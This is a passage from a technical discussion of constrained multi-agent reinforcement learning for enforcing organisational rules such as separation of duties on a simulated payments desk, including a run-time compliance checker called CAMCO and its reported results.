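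These results concern what the learner doesn't know. If the model is small and fully known, the linear programme for a CMDP gives the right answer even when the cost limit is zero, because duality for linear programmes doesn't need a strictly feasible point. The model of the payments desk is partly known. An auditor can look up who filed a request before approving it, so the designer can build separation of duties into a safe action set without a multiplier. The same goes for role permissions and frozen accounts.

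The learner faces more uncertainty with deadlines and head counts. Whether an auditor can safely start another job depends on how long the next review will take, and whether it can leave depends on what the other auditor is about to do. A filter for these rules has to look ahead, and for head counts it also has to consider both auditors at once. The loss of strict feasibility matters most for these organisational rules.

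### Observation, blame and changes of role

Even a correct cost is of little use if the agent can't observe what the rule refers to. Suppose the desk hides filers' names from auditors and gives them no other clue to who filed a request, and an auditor filed 20% of the requests it handles. The training program has access to the names and can assign a cost to every breach, but the auditor's policy can't use them. The auditor must either approve nothing or break the rule in about 20% of its approvals. The designer has to reveal the name or have another program check it.

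A shared limit above zero also fails to distinguish one agent's repeated lapses from lapses spread across the team. Suppose each payment needs a receipt, and the desk tolerates ten missing receipts a month. The shared cost is the same whether one agent loses all ten or each of the five loses two. A manager would probably talk to the agent in the first case and look at the filing system in the second. Adding a limit of two per agent would separate the cases, but it would also penalise an agent who lost three receipts in a month when nobody else lost any. Credit assignment of the kind Zheng and colleagues use doesn't help, because it leaves the team's limit unchanged.

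A Lagrange multiplier doesn't explain much either. If the designer adds all the desk's rules into one cost, a high multiplier doesn't show which rule is responsible. Separate costs give each rule its own multiplier, but this still doesn't identify the agent or the payment involved. The practical remedy is to log each breach before adding up the costs.

Staff changes are harder to handle. With one manager, two auditors and two clerks, there are 30 ways to assign five agents to the roles. If the state includes the roles and the agents trained under all 30 assignments, they can swap roles without further training. If they trained under only one, the cost function remains correct after a swap, but the policies have not been trained for the new assignment. A new rule usually requires a new cost, more training and perhaps a new entry in the state.

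### Checking actions at run time

Companies may prefer to enforce such rules when the agents act, so that a change takes effect at once. Pasupuleti, Allala and colleagues (2026), in *Safe and Policy-Compliant Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI*, propose a system for this called CAMCO. It sits between the agents and the company's software and looks for the joint action $\mathbf{a}=(a_1,\dots,a_n)$ that solves

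$$\max_{\mathbf{a}}\ \sum_i U_i(s,a_i)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \Phi(\mathbf{a})=1,\quad \sum_i R_i(a_i)\le\tau,\quad a_i\in F_i(s)$$

Here $U_i$ is the usefulness of agent $i$'s action, $R_i$ is its risk, and $\tau$ is the most risk the company accepts. The set $F_i(s)$ contains the actions open to agent $i$ in the current state $s$, given its permissions. The function $\Phi$ is 1 only if the actions together satisfy every policy, such as separation of duties or a chain of approvals.

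Each agent proposes an action, and CAMCO replaces a forbidden proposal with the nearest permitted one. If the combined actions still break a policy or carry too much risk, CAMCO increases the penalty on risk, a Lagrange multiplier, and has the agents propose again. After a fixed number of failed rounds, it returns the agents to their last compliant configuration or passes the case to a person.

Pasupuleti and colleagues tested CAMCO on three simulated office tasks. In one, which they ran 500 times, a requester, a manager, a compliance officer and a chief financial officer handled payment approvals.

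| Method | Joint actions that broke a policy | Runs without a feasible decision | Usefulness, compared with no constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraints | 23.4% | 0% | 100% |
| Fixed rules without negotiation | 0% | 12.8% | 71.3% |
| A separate Lagrange multiplier for each agent | 4.6% | 3.2% | 93.4% |
| CAMCO | 0% | 1.2% | 96.8% |

CAMCO accepts a joint action only if it satisfies every policy, so it has no violations by design. The comparison with fixed rules is more interesting, because they were equally compliant but blocked far more decisions. The result for separate multipliers supports the argument for joint costs, but it isn't evidence against CMDPs in general, because that method didn't check the agents' actions together. Pasupuleti and colleagues have not yet tested CAMCO with the policy software that companies use.

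The formal model also handles some of the desk's rules badly. $\Phi$ depends on the current actions and not on the state, so it can't depend on who filed a request last week unless the proposed action includes the name. Raising the penalty on risk may not help if both auditors want to leave and neither action counts as risky. The convergence theorem guarantees a feasible decision or a failure within a fixed number of rounds, which is true of any procedure with a cap on its rounds. Returning to an earlier configuration doesn't extend a deadline, so if a review is due within the hour, doing nothing breaks the rule.

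The main advantage of a run-time check is that when the company changes a policy, the change applies to the next decision without retraining. But the agents may still plan as though the old policy were in force, which is the problem of filtering too late that Kalweit and colleagues described. Suppose the desk introduces separation of duties after training. An auditor files an urgent request in the afternoon, expecting to approve it later. By the time the check blocks the approval, the manager and the other auditor have gone offline. An auditor trained under the rule could have learned to file the request while one of them was still online.
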